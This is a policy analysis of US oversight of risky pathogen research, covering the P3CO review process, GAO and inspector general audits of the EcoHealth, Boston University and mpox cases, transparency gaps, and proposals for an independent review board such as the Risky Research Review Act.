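There is no sign that NIAID ignored advice it disliked from the HHS review group. By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all for flu research. NIAID followed its advice on two of them, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress. The group would have allowed the third with extra precautions, but NIH went further and funded it only after the researchers had switched to methods that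 didn't involve an enhanced pathogen.

The more serious weakness was in how funding agencies decided what to refer. The rule covered research "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and HHS never said how likely that had to be. One expert told GAO that some people would take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others certain. An experiment with a 30% chance of producing a pandemic virus would escape review on either reading. HHS and CDC officials agreed that a clearer standard would help. NIH officials said the existing one was adequate, although NIAID had found it necessary to write its own guidance.

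The policy also defined the pathogen narrowly, as one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, and the policy exempted surveillance and vaccine development. In a January 2023 draft report, NSABB warned that the emphasis on "highly" could lead officials to overlook some research. It wanted the definition to include pathogens only moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

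### Why so few projects reached HHS

Three reviews in nearly five years looks low compared with the 21 projects that NIH identified in 2014. The number of reviews had risen only to four by July 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers changed three of the four reviewed projects to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth.

Some of the reasons are innocent. Few laboratories do this work, and the other HHS agencies that might have referred projects, CDC and the Food and Drug Administration, did not fund it. P3CO was also narrower than the pause, since it applied only if the result was likely to threaten people on a large scale, while the pause had covered experiments that made a virus more dangerous in any mammal.

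NIAID's committee also let applicants avoid the HHS review by removing the worrying experiments or submitting a new proposal. If many did so, P3CO may have prevented more dangerous work than its four cases suggest. But HHS did not publish how many projects researchers withdrew after a referral, so the low count could mean that the policy deterred risky proposals or that it missed them.

GAO judged P3CO by five criteria it also uses for nuclear safety. It found shortcomings in two, transparency and the ability to perform reviews. It could not assess a third, technical expertise, because HHS would not say enough about who the reviewers were.

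GAO did not find fault with P3CO's independence, which it judged by whether the overseer is "structurally distinct and separate from the entities it oversees". NIAID is separate from the universities it funds. But P3CO was also supposed to check NIAID's own funding decisions, and NIAID's staff controlled what the HHS group could review. The White House had seen this problem in 2017, when it suggested that reviewers should not report to the head of the body proposing to fund the research. The HHS group met that standard, but the NIAID committee evidently did not.

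GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the reviews. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not done either.

### The EcoHealth grant

EcoHealth Alliance is a New York nonprofit that studies how animal diseases reach people. In May 2014 it won the NIH grant that helped pay for the disputed coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The HHS Office of Inspector General, a departmental watchdog separate from NIH, later audited NIH's supervision of this grant and two others and published the results in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023).

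In May 2016, NIAID staff read a progress report and told EcoHealth that the planned hybrid coronaviruses might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were very unlikely to cause disease, and offered to stop work and inform NIAID if any of them grew much better than expected. A month later, NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made EcoHealth's offer, the main safeguard, a condition of the grant.

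NIAID reviewed the grant again in 2018, under P3CO, and decided not to refer it. NIH officials told GAO that nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected humans, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens, and that nobody expected the experiments to make them more dangerous to people. At least one of the viruses could infect human cells in a dish, but NIH evidently did not consider that enough. NIAID did require EcoHealth to notify it immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the natural strain.

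EcoHealth's report on the following year's work was due at the end of September 2019. HHS rules gave NIH 30 days to follow up on a late report, but NIH did not ask for this one until July 2021. EcoHealth submitted it that August, 22 months late. NIH then concluded that one of the viruses had exceeded the growth limit and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately.

EcoHealth disputes nearly all of this. It says it tried to submit the report in July 2019, but NIH's website locked it out because the grant had been renewed. It also says it had described the same experiment in its previous report, in 2018, and that NIH misread the results. The auditors found a draft from July 2019 in the system but no messages about a technical problem. NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment, and EcoHealth could not get the original records from Wuhan. EcoHealth says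 NIH asked for those records 18 months after ordering EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute.

The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification, but found that NIH had never explained what "immediate" meant. NIH promised to define the term within 90 days of the audit. The government's audit website still lists the recommendation to do so as open.

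NIH told the auditors that neither experiment was connected with the virus that causes COVID-19. A staff report by House Oversight Committee Democrats likewise found no evidence that work under the grant had created that virus. Republicans on the House subcommittee investigating the pandemic concluded in December 2024 that it had probably begun with a laboratory or research accident. The audit can't settle this disagreement because the auditors did not assess the science. They could disallow expenses, but they said that whether the research had needed a P3CO review was "beyond our scope and expertise".

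NIH's handling of EcoHealth in the spring of 2020 is harder to defend. On April 24, days after raising concerns that the Wuhan institute might have released the COVID-19 virus, NIH terminated EcoHealth's grant. It gave a reason that federal rules do not allow and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. NIH had to reinstate the grant in July but immediately suspended it.

Meanwhile, NIAID was considering another EcoHealth application, to study animal viruses in Southeast Asia. On April 30, NIAID staff noticed a reference to possible enhanced pandemic pathogens. They asked EcoHealth about it, received an answer on May 5 and decided on May 7 that the work did not qualify. They thought it might later qualify and suggested a condition that would stop the work if it did, but they did not refer the question to NIAID's own committee. NIAID awarded the grant in June. The decision may have been scientifically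 correct, but it is hard to reconcile with an instruction to err on the side of inclusion.

### Boston University's hybrid virus

Boston University's experiment combining two COVID-19 strains never reached P3CO review. The university had decided not to consult NIAID, which learned of the experiment only when the results appeared in 2022.

Federal law did not cover the Boston hybrid either. In April 2021, an official at another research institution voluntarily told the select agent program about planned work that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. CDC responded that November by adding hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to the select agent list. The new rule did not apply to the Boston hybrid because it contained no material from the original SARS virus.

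CDC did not list the COVID-19 virus itself because testing laboratories would have had to report every positive sample, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have worked on vaccines and drugs. CDC can exempt people during an emergency, but only for 60 days, and the pandemic had already lasted more than two years.

NIAID has a fairly good defense, because it could not refer an experiment that nobody had told it about. P3CO applied only to proposals for HHS funding, and the university did not think this experiment was one. It is debatable whether the university should have asked anyway, and whether a virus deadlier than one of its parents but milder than the other counts as enhanced. Because NIAID never assessed the experiment, the case is better evidence against leaving the first decision to universities than against NIAID's judgment.

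### The mpox proposal

In the mpox case, NIH both oversaw the research and did it. In a 2022 interview with Science, Bernard Moss, a virologist in NIAID's own laboratories, described an experiment that would have combined a deadly strain of mpox with one that spread more easily. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee began asking about it that October.

NIH's biosafety committee approved the experiment on June 30, 2015, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024). For well over a year, however, HHS and NIH told the House committee that nobody had formally proposed or planned it. The statements that the House committee called misleading include a letter from Moss dated June 30, 2023. Axios (2024) reported that HHS eventually admitted the researchers had received permission.

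Moss and agency officials insisted that nobody had carried out the experiment. The research also fell outside the official definition because mpox did not count as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*. The committee estimated in its report that the resulting virus could have killed 10% to 15% of the people it infected. By July 2024 the committee had concluded that NIAID "cannot be trusted to oversee its own research of pathogens", and it was still demanding documents and threatening a subpoena.

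That conclusion came from Republicans in an election year, and it goes further than the evidence. A biosafety committee's approval doesn't show that it misjudged the risk. Poor records could also explain the false statements, though that is hard to believe of Moss, who was writing about his own research. But HHS's admission doesn't depend on anyone's politics. NIH gave Congress wrong information about its own laboratories when it had minutes with the correct information in its files.

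NIH was also slow to apply P3CO to research in its own laboratories. Its policy did not require internal reviewers to check this research for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens until September 2022, nearly five years after P3CO began.

### What the May 2024 policy would have changed

In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace P3CO and the separate rules on dual-use research. It divided risky work into two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern, which the policy expanded from 15 agents and toxins to everything on the select agent list. The university and the funding agency would share oversight of this work.

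Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which HHS or another parent department would also review. The definition followed some of NSABB's advice. A pathogen could qualify if it was likely to cause "moderate to severe disease", so it no longer had to be highly virulent. An experiment could also qualify if it helped a virus evade existing immunity. The definition no longer depended on what the virus had been made from.

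NIH's main argument about the EcoHealth grant was that the original bat viruses were not known to infect people. The new, broader definition would have weakened that argument. The deadlier mpox strain is a select agent, so Moss's proposal would have needed a check for dual-use risks. The definition might have covered the Boston experiment, but the researchers and their university would still have decided first whether it did.

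The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. In January, the incoming Trump administration told agencies to consider delaying rules that were not yet in force, and an executive order in May called for a replacement with stronger enforcement, audits and a clearer scope. The replacement arrived in July 2026. So the government dropped its most thorough attempt to repair the old system before anyone could see how well it worked. The policy would still have left funding agencies with the final decision on their own grants.

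### Which failures an independent reviewer would fix

The third premise in the argument for independent review is that past reviews have failed in important ways. Nobody has shown that any of these three projects made anyone ill. GAO reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts, and found no outbreak that had definitely come from such research, although one of the experts blamed the research for COVID-19. The failures matter mainly as evidence of what reviewers might miss in the future under the same system.

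The missing EcoHealth report was a failure of monitoring, and independent oversight would probably have done little to prevent it. NIH also failed to notice for at least five years that EcoHealth was not making legally required public reports of the money it passed to other organizations. NIH had nothing obvious to gain from overlooking this, so neglect is the more likely explanation. An automatic reminder and a clear deadline would have been cheaper and more useful than a new agency.

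Late discovery is also mostly a separate problem from agencies reviewing their own grants. An independent panel that reviewed grant proposals would have missed the Boston experiment just as NIAID did. Even if EcoHealth's report had arrived on time, NIH would have read it about four months after the year's work had ended. Only people in the laboratory and their colleagues can raise an alarm during an experiment, so they need to know exactly what to report and when. Fear of an outside authority might make them less willing to report.

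If NIAID's staff could not agree on what "reasonably anticipated" meant, outside reviewers would not find it any clearer. But vagueness is more harmful when reviewers have a stake in the answer, because they can choose the convenient reading in good faith. A precise rule would therefore reduce the need for independent reviewers. However, virologists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, so no rule is likely to remove the need for judgment.

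Independent review would help most in deciding which grants to refer to HHS. NIAID considered three EcoHealth grants under P3CO and referred none of them. It may have been right each time, but the auditors couldn't tell, and for one of the grants NIAID gave them no record that it had considered a referral. A reviewer with no stake in the grants would have been better placed to make those decisions, or at least to make them credible. The same is true of NIH's own laboratories, where the researcher, the biosafety committee and the funder all belong to one agency.

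Replacing the HHS group with independent experts would not have been enough. NIAID followed or exceeded the group's advice, and the group's main handicap was that it could review only the projects NIAID sent. An independent panel would have needed the power to search NIAID's files and choose projects itself, because otherwise it would probably have received the same four projects.

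## What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the government could tell whether NIAID had sent HHS the right projects. This concern underlies the fourth premise, that outsiders cannot see enough of these reviews to correct them. They would need to see the proposal, the risk assessment, the reviewers' names, the reasons for the decision, and reports of anything that later went wrong.

| What a checker needs | Who holds it | What the public can see |
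|---|---|---|
| The proposal | The researcher, the university and the funding agency | A title and summary if NIH funds it, and usually nothing if NIH refuses |
| The risk assessment | The researcher, the university's committees and the agency | Often just a risk group and a biosafety level |
| The reviewers' names | The university, or HHS for P3CO | Members of biosafety committees, but not of the P3CO panel |
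| The reasons for the decision | The university, NIH and HHS | Short notes in university minutes, and almost nothing from P3CO |
| Incident reports | The university, NIH and the select agent program | Yearly totals for select agents, and some individual reports on request |

The public can therefore see more of the university's review, which is mainly about containment, than of the federal review, which decided whether an experiment was worth the risk.

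### The anonymous federal panel

HHS kept the names of the P3CO reviewers even from GAO, whose auditors asked for them several times, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. Chris Hassell, who chaired the panel, said NIH staff had received threats from people who thought the staff were involved in gain-of-function research. GAO never saw the threats. Hassell at first refused to give the names to the House committee that oversees HHS, but eventually gave it some in confidence.

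GAO audits classified military programs, so threats are a poor reason to withhold the reviewers' names from it, though they are a good reason to keep the names off a website. Without the names, GAO couldn't check whether the reviewers understood virology or had ties to the applicants.

Applicants knew little more than outsiders. The team that wanted to study mutations in the COVID-19 virus had no template for its submission and had to guess what the reviewers wanted. It applied for its grant in February 2022 and learned in July 2024 that the panel had rejected the project, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. This is one of the few public accounts of a P3CO review. The team's leader gave it to Undark anonymously, for fear of a public backlash, and the reviewers are also unnamed. HHS did not address the details.

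The policy the White House published in May 2024 would not have helped outsiders much. Lipsitch gave it an A minus overall but told the New York Times he was disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about the risky research under review (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The ITPRB, which took over federal review in July 2026, does have to report on its work.

### What universities now publish

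University biosafety committees have become easier to follow. In March 2025, NIH told institutions to post the minutes of every committee meeting from June 1 onward, as soon as the committee had approved them. Institutions must also list each member by name and role. Unposted older minutes are still available on request, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *IBC Meeting Minutes*.

Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* lists a meeting for every month from June 2025 to March 2026. NIH (2025) posted the minutes of its own committee in Bethesda, with the members' names. These two examples don't show how many other institutions have complied.

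A typical entry is short. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025), for example, includes a project on the genes that help a common bacterium, group B strep, cause disease. The entry gives the project's title, risk group and biosafety level, and says that the committee approved it but asked the researcher to clarify some points. A reader could notice an obviously inadequate biosafety level, but could not work out why the members thought the risk was acceptable.

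Institutions also decide what to remove from their minutes. Virginia Tech has its lawyers review minutes before posting them. Portland State University may redact anything "confidential, proprietary, or security-sensitive", which could cover a lot. The committee at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) read the rule more narrowly and thought it could hide a project's title only to protect trade and patent secrets, or campus or national security.

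The same committee noted that it did not have to post anything about research outside the NIH Guidelines. A study of an unmodified dangerous virus might therefore never appear. NIH's August 2026 draft policy would close much of this gap by covering unmodified human pathogens. NIH also asked for comments on standard templates for minutes and incident reports, which would make institutions easier to compare.

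### Accident reports and the reporters who request them

The United States has no national register of laboratory accidents. The select agent program publishes yearly totals, but a 2002 law bars federal agencies from releasing records that would show which laboratory holds which agent. NIH receives reports of accidents with genetically modified material. An accident with an unmodified microbe that isn't a select agent may not be reported to either the program or NIH. Snyder and colleagues, who want an independent federal agency to oversee laboratories, found little public information about accidents or about the safety measures in place.

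Much of what the public knows about individual accidents comes from journalists who use the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and similar state laws. In 2023 the investigative reporter Alison Young described an accident in Kawaoka's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin. In December 2019 a trainee's air hose came loose during an experiment with ferrets and an altered H5N1 virus. The university began a quarantine, then ended it after concluding that there had been no real exposure. It told NIH about the accident about two months later. Nobody fell ill, and the university may have been right, but its own judgment about the exposure also determined how urgently it had to report the accident.

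Reporters at The Intercept obtained more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents about accidents. In one case, a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis pricked her finger in 2016 while working with chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. She told her supervisor only after she became ill, and the public did not learn of the infection until 2022.

Records requests produce good examples but are a poor basis for statistics, because reporters tend to ask about laboratories they already suspect and state records laws generally cover public universities but not private ones. A national register could help supply the accident rates that Fouchier and his critics had to estimate.

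Records requests also fail if officials keep their messages out of government files. David Morens, a senior adviser to NIAID's director from 2006 to 2022, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to conspiring to defraud the United States. After NIH terminated the coronavirus grant that had supported work in Wuhan, he and two people whom prosecutors did not name agreed to correspond through his personal Gmail account to hide the messages from records requests. They exchanged confidential NIH information and discussed how to get the grant restored. One of them, the grant's recipient, sent Morens wine. Morens then proposed to earn it by writing a journal commentary arguing that COVID-19 had a natural origin, according to the prosecutors' statement, which Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge reprinted as *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty*.

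Morens had boasted that he "learned from our foia lady here how to make emails disappear". Harper's *DOJ prosecutes single FOIA dodger while defending systemwide evasion* calls his conduct "egregious and wrong" but notes that the government normally treats such evasion as a civil matter, so the law has little force. The Intercept (2026) doubted that prosecutors would have charged him if the people requesting his records had been less friendly to the Trump administration. He faced up to five years in prison. His sentencing was set for November 12 (Associated Press, *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records*, 2026).

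His plea is evidence that an official at the funding agency secretly helped a grant recipient fight the agency's decision, and that the public's right to request records did not stop him. It is not evidence about where the virus came from.

### The origin of COVID-19

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how little outsiders can establish when governments hold the records. In June 2025 a World Health Organization (WHO) panel of 27 experts reported that the available evidence favored a natural origin, with the virus passing to people directly from bats or through another animal. The panel left the question open because "much of the information needed to evaluate fully all hypotheses has not been provided" (WHO, 2025).

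WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work done in the city's laboratories and how safely it was done. China had shared none of this, according to Medical Dialogues' *Zoonotic spillover or lab leak?*. China's health commission rejected part of a WHO panel's report and complained of manipulation by "certain countries and individuals", according to *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025) from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster.

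China withheld records about the markets as well as the laboratories, and either set could embarrass the government, so its refusal is not necessarily a sign of guilt. WHO's director-general also said that other governments had not shown WHO their intelligence reports on the subject, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

American agencies have seen more evidence than outsiders, but they also disagree. In March 2023, the FBI and the Energy Department thought a laboratory origin of COVID-19 more likely, while four other agencies favored natural transmission, according to ThePrint. The CIA shifted to favoring a laboratory origin in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had low confidence in this conclusion and had not based it on new intelligence.

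The newest official statement is much more confident. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. At least some of them are more cautious than the title. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, a 2020 assessment argued that the Wuhan institute had the capabilities and research needed for a leak, but did not conclude that one had happened. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a memo from January 2025, when officials still regarded the question as unresolved and were planning an outside study. The memo does not name a panel or indicate whether anyone appointed one.

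The disclosures are more informative about American officials than about the virus. In early 2020 Fauci and Collins took part in private discussions that acknowledged a laboratory leak as a possibility. The public learned of this more than a year later, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The participants were right to take the possibility seriously, and the discussions are not evidence that a leak occurred. But Fauci and Collins led the agencies that had funded work at the Wuhan institute, and some prominent virologists were publicly treating the idea as disreputable. If the discussions had been public from the start, the participants would have been harder to accuse of a cover-up.

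The documents released in 2026 also show that intelligence officials considered asking Fauci to review their assessment of the virus's origin, but sensibly decided against it because people would think he had a conflict of interest (The Washington Times, 2026).

Congress has had less success with subpoenas. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has accused Fauci for years of lying about the pandemic. He released more than a thousand pages of Fauci's diary and summoned him to a hearing on July 29, 2026. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Dr. Fauci again faces questions from Senate Republicans about pandemic origins* (2026) noted that some of the uncertainty in the diary had already appeared in Fauci's memoir. More than 150 scientists signed a letter calling the accusations absurd, and in 2024 a Republican-led House panel found no evidence of wrongdoing by Fauci.

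Fauci refused to answer more than 100 questions, including one about the color of his tie. He cited his constitutional right against self-incrimination and pointed to Paul's statements that he belonged in prison. President Biden had pardoned him for anything he did from 2014 to January 2025, but prosecutors could still have charged him over new testimony. On August 6 the committee voted 8 to 5, along party lines, to hold him in contempt. Paul referred the matter to the Justice Department without a vote of the full Senate. A lawyer interviewed for *Why was Fauci held in contempt for pleading the 5th* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026) said a court would probably reject a prosecution based on such a referral. The department told the Associated Press (2026) that it was reviewing the referral, and it does not appear to have charged him by early December.

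The Fauci hearing produced no new information about the virus. A witness who expects prosecution has a strong reason to stay silent.

### Reasons to keep some things secret

The proposals that most need checking are also the most dangerous to disclose. A proposal for a dangerous experiment explains how to do it, so publishing the proposal could be as harmful as publishing the result. Even a refusal can be an information hazard. If a panel announced that it had rejected a project because the altered virus would probably spread between people, attackers would learn that experts thought the idea feasible.

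But most of what the public can't see would be useless to an attacker. Knowing that an air hose came loose in Wisconsin, or who the reviewers were, wouldn't help anyone build a virus. Officials can easily use a good argument for keeping methods secret to withhold facts that would merely embarrass them.

A company with an unreleased vaccine has reasonable concerns about trade secrets. These matter less for publicly funded virology, since the researchers intend to publish. A scientist may fear that a rival will take an idea, but a university can delay posting the details until the paper is out.

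The fear of harassment has some basis. Fauci told the Senate that he had received death threats. Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, told Undark that students in the field may worry about personal attacks when they publish. Naming an official who approved an unpopular experiment could expose that person to the same treatment, and good candidates might refuse to serve. NIH already uses a partial solution for its ordinary grant panels, publishing the members' names without revealing who judged which application.

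The remaining worry is that people will stop reporting accidents if the reports become public. Aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by protecting the person who reports and publishing what happened. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report unsafe events to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names and puts many of the reports in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, does not use these reports to punish the people who sent them, unless they involve accidents or crimes. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

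Snyder and colleagues want something similar for laboratories. Their proposed agency would treat most violations as a chance to learn, but would immediately punish recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. A separate office would give technical advice, so that a worried biosafety officer could ask a question without alerting an inspector. NIH's proposed center for near misses follows the same reasoning, but if NIH ran the center, laboratories would be reporting their mistakes to their main funder.

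In aviation, removing a name from a report usually hides the person, because thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft. But if only a dozen laboratories do the riskiest experiments, a virologist could probably identify the laboratory from the virus and the type of animal. The center could combine reports from many laboratories or leave out the virus, but either would make the reports less useful to the people trying to learn from them.

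### What each audience could see

Openness does not have to mean giving everyone the whole file. A workable division might look like this.

| Item | Publish | Show only to cleared reviewers | Withhold from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Title, purpose, institution and funder, unless the idea itself is the hazard | Full methods and expected results | Commercial secrets that don't affect safety |
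| Risk assessment | Biosafety level and required precautions | Predictions about how the altered microbe would behave | Alarm codes and the exact location of stored samples |
| Reviewers' names | Members, expertise and financial or professional ties | Who judged which proposal | Home addresses and other private details |
| Reasons for the decision | Outcome and a short explanation, after a delay if necessary | The full reasoning and any dissent | Intelligence sources that the reviewer doesn't need |
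| Incident reports | What happened, where, and what the laboratory changed | Details of a microbe that could help an attacker | Medical records and the names of people who report near misses |

Congress would have to amend the 2002 law before federal agencies could publish some of this information for select agents. Agencies could publish other information right away, such as how many proposals they screened, referred, changed and refused. Those figures would have helped explain why so few P3CO reviews took place.

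A useful check on whether NIAID was right about the EcoHealth grants would have needed someone with access to the full proposals and enough knowledge of coronaviruses to question NIAID's predictions. Publication alone would not have settled the question, and even the auditors who had access to NIAID's files could not judge the science.

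## What makes a reviewer independent, and the boards and agencies proposed

The auditors of the EcoHealth grants had no stake in the outcome, but they lacked the power to stop the research as well as the expertise to judge it. NSABB had the expertise in 2012 but could only advise. A reviewer can be an outsider in one respect and fall short in others, so it helps to define independence by five separate tests:

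1. The reviewer does not belong or report to an agency that does, funds or promotes the research.
2. The individuals who decide have no personal stake in the answer, such as a grant, a company or a close colleague's career.
3. The decision binds the people who want to do or fund the research.
4. Politicians cannot dismiss reviewers for reaching a decision they dislike.
5. The reviewers are expert enough to question an applicant's predictions.

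Power and expertise are distinct from independence, but a reviewer needs both to correct mistakes. GAO's criteria for effective oversight include both, and *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* (Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz, 2024) proposes a new agency designed to meet those criteria. GAO defines independence only by which organization the reviewer belongs to, so its definition doesn't cover personal ties or job security.

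### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Snyder and colleagues name the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as one model for their proposed agency. The NRC came out of an earlier attempt to separate decisions about safety from promotion of the industry. Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the country's nuclear program. In 1954 it also made the commission responsible for encouraging private companies to build power reactors and for licensing those reactors. By the early 1970s, critics complained that the commission was neglecting safety for fear of holding the industry back. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Its regulators became the NRC, and its research and development programs went to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

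The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, since an official who ordered a reactor to close no longer damaged a program that the same agency was trying to expand. But the NRC inherited its staff and their habits from the old commission. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The accident also hurt the industry by greatly increasing public opposition to new plants.

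Economists call this problem regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery because companies know more than the regulator about their own plants, hire its former staff, and attend every hearing, while most members of the public have too little at stake individually to take part.

The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio is a well-known example. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted it shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost.

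Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that the NRC has been so cautious that hardly anyone builds reactors. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Evidently, a legislature that separates promotion from regulation can later undo part of that separation.

Virology has no industry with comparable money, but its researchers would similarly know more than the people overseeing them. A board that reviewed the riskiest experiments would hear from the same dozen or so laboratories year after year and would depend on them for much of what it knew. If Congress staffed the board by transferring NIAID's reviewers, they would probably bring their assumptions with them.

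### The Risky Research Review Act

Rand Paul introduced the *Risky Research Review Act* (S. 854) in the U.S. Senate in March 2025 with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. The bill would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, a separate agency that would decide whether any part of the federal government may fund high-risk life sciences research.

P3CO had covered only the health department. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), a report on an earlier version of the bill, points out that other departments also support research on these pathogens. The Defense Department's inspector general had found many awards to organizations in China and other countries that involved pathogens with pandemic potential. None of the awards the inspector general reviewed involved enhancing a pathogen, but the department's records were too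 limited to show the full extent of such funding.

The president would appoint nine members: an executive director, who must be a distinguished life scientist, five other scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. Each could serve up to two four-year terms. Anyone who had been a federal employee in the previous three years would be ineligible.

Members of the commission proposed in the bill could keep their outside jobs, and up to four at a time could be former employees or subcontractors of five government bodies, including NIAID and the Defense Department. The limit does not mention scientists whose laboratories depend on NIAID grants. These rules are looser than the Heritage Foundation's call for a commission "free of any government agency biases or private financial interests", which the conservative think tank, a supporter of the bill, repeats in its article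 *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*.

A board member who does high-risk research would have to disclose it. If the Office of Government Ethics found a conflict, the board could respond with anything from recusal to removal. Staff would face a stricter rule than voting members, since no staff member could take part in any federally funded research.

The bill's main strength is the power it gives the board. An agency could not fund high-risk research unless a majority of the board approved, and the board would set the minimum containment and security for each project. The agency's head could ask for a meeting to discuss a refusal but could not overrule it. Agencies would also have to notify the board at least 30 days before any life sciences award, and the board could choose to review projects that nobody had referred. That would remove P3CO's worst weakness,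 its dependence on referrals from NIAID.

The definitions would have covered some of the research that P3CO missed. Gain-of-function research would mean an experiment that "may enhance" the transmissibility or virulence of a high-consequence pathogen, a much lower threshold than P3CO's "reasonably anticipated". The list of such pathogens includes mpox and the group of coronaviruses to which the SARS virus, the COVID-19 virus and EcoHealth's bat viruses belong. NIH could not have argued that the bat viruses fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that they infect people. But almost any change to a virus may conceivably enhance it, so the board would have to decide how seriously to take small chances.

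The bill allows the board only 25 staff to do this, besides the executive director, and authorizes $30 million a year. NIH alone makes more than 58,000 research awards annually, according to Snyder and colleagues, or over 2,300 notices for each staff member. The board would not have to review them all, and most would need only a glance, but staff in a hurry would have to trust the applicant's description.

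To make that description more reliable, the bill would require applicants to attest, under penalty of perjury, whether their project is high-risk and whether they are working with any select agent. A university that answered yes to either question would have to disclose every funder of its active research. The funding agency would then have to certify the answer about risk, even if it was no. Applicants who knowingly gave a false answer could lose access to federal money, and agency employees who knowingly failed to check could permanently lose their security clearances.

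Perjury requires "knowingly" making a false statement, so the threat would do little about someone who is overconfident but sincerely believes that an altered virus will be harmless. It might work better on a university that prefers not to ask about the risks.

Under the bill, researchers who realized mid-project that their work might have become high-risk would have 24 hours to pause it and five days to notify the funding agency in writing. Current federal policy is stricter, requiring an immediate halt and notice within 24 hours. The bill would leave the agency to decide whether the research was high-risk. If the agency decided it wasn't, the laboratory could resume, and the agency would not have to tell the board. The board could demand the records, but only if it knew there was something to ask about. NIAID could therefore have handled an unexpected result from EcoHealth's experiments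 much as it actually did.

GAO would audit the board "periodically", with no fixed interval. The board would also publish an annual report, but the deadline for the first one depends on when the board sets up an expert panel, which it would not have to do. A more serious drafting problem is that for three months, high-risk research would need approval that nobody could give. The ban on funding it without approval would begin 180 days after the bill became law, but the board's power to approve it would begin only after 270 days.

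The committee Paul chairs approved the bill 11 to 2 in July 2025. Three Democrats voted for it, according to *Business Meeting on July 30, 2025*, by the committee's chief clerk, Kilbride (2025). The bill's official record (U.S. Congress, 2025) shows that the committee sent it to the full Senate that September without amendment. The matching House bill had not left committee when the record was last updated, in January 2026.

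The Senate does not appear to have voted on S. 854 by early December 2026. The committee also approved the 2024 version, by 8 votes to 1, but it never reached a floor vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). S. 854 will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it has become law. A sponsor would then have to reintroduce it, and Paul would need a new Democratic partner because Peters did not run for re-election.

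### Removal protection after Trump v. Slaughter

Under S. 854, the president could remove board members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, malfeasance or incapacity, and would have to report the reasons to Congress within ten days. The limit on reasons for removal is now probably unenforceable.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, telling them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and a 1935 Supreme Court precedent had upheld that restriction. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the restriction in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of the precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive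 power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise it for him. It counted making binding rules, enforcing laws and suing on the government's behalf as executive power.

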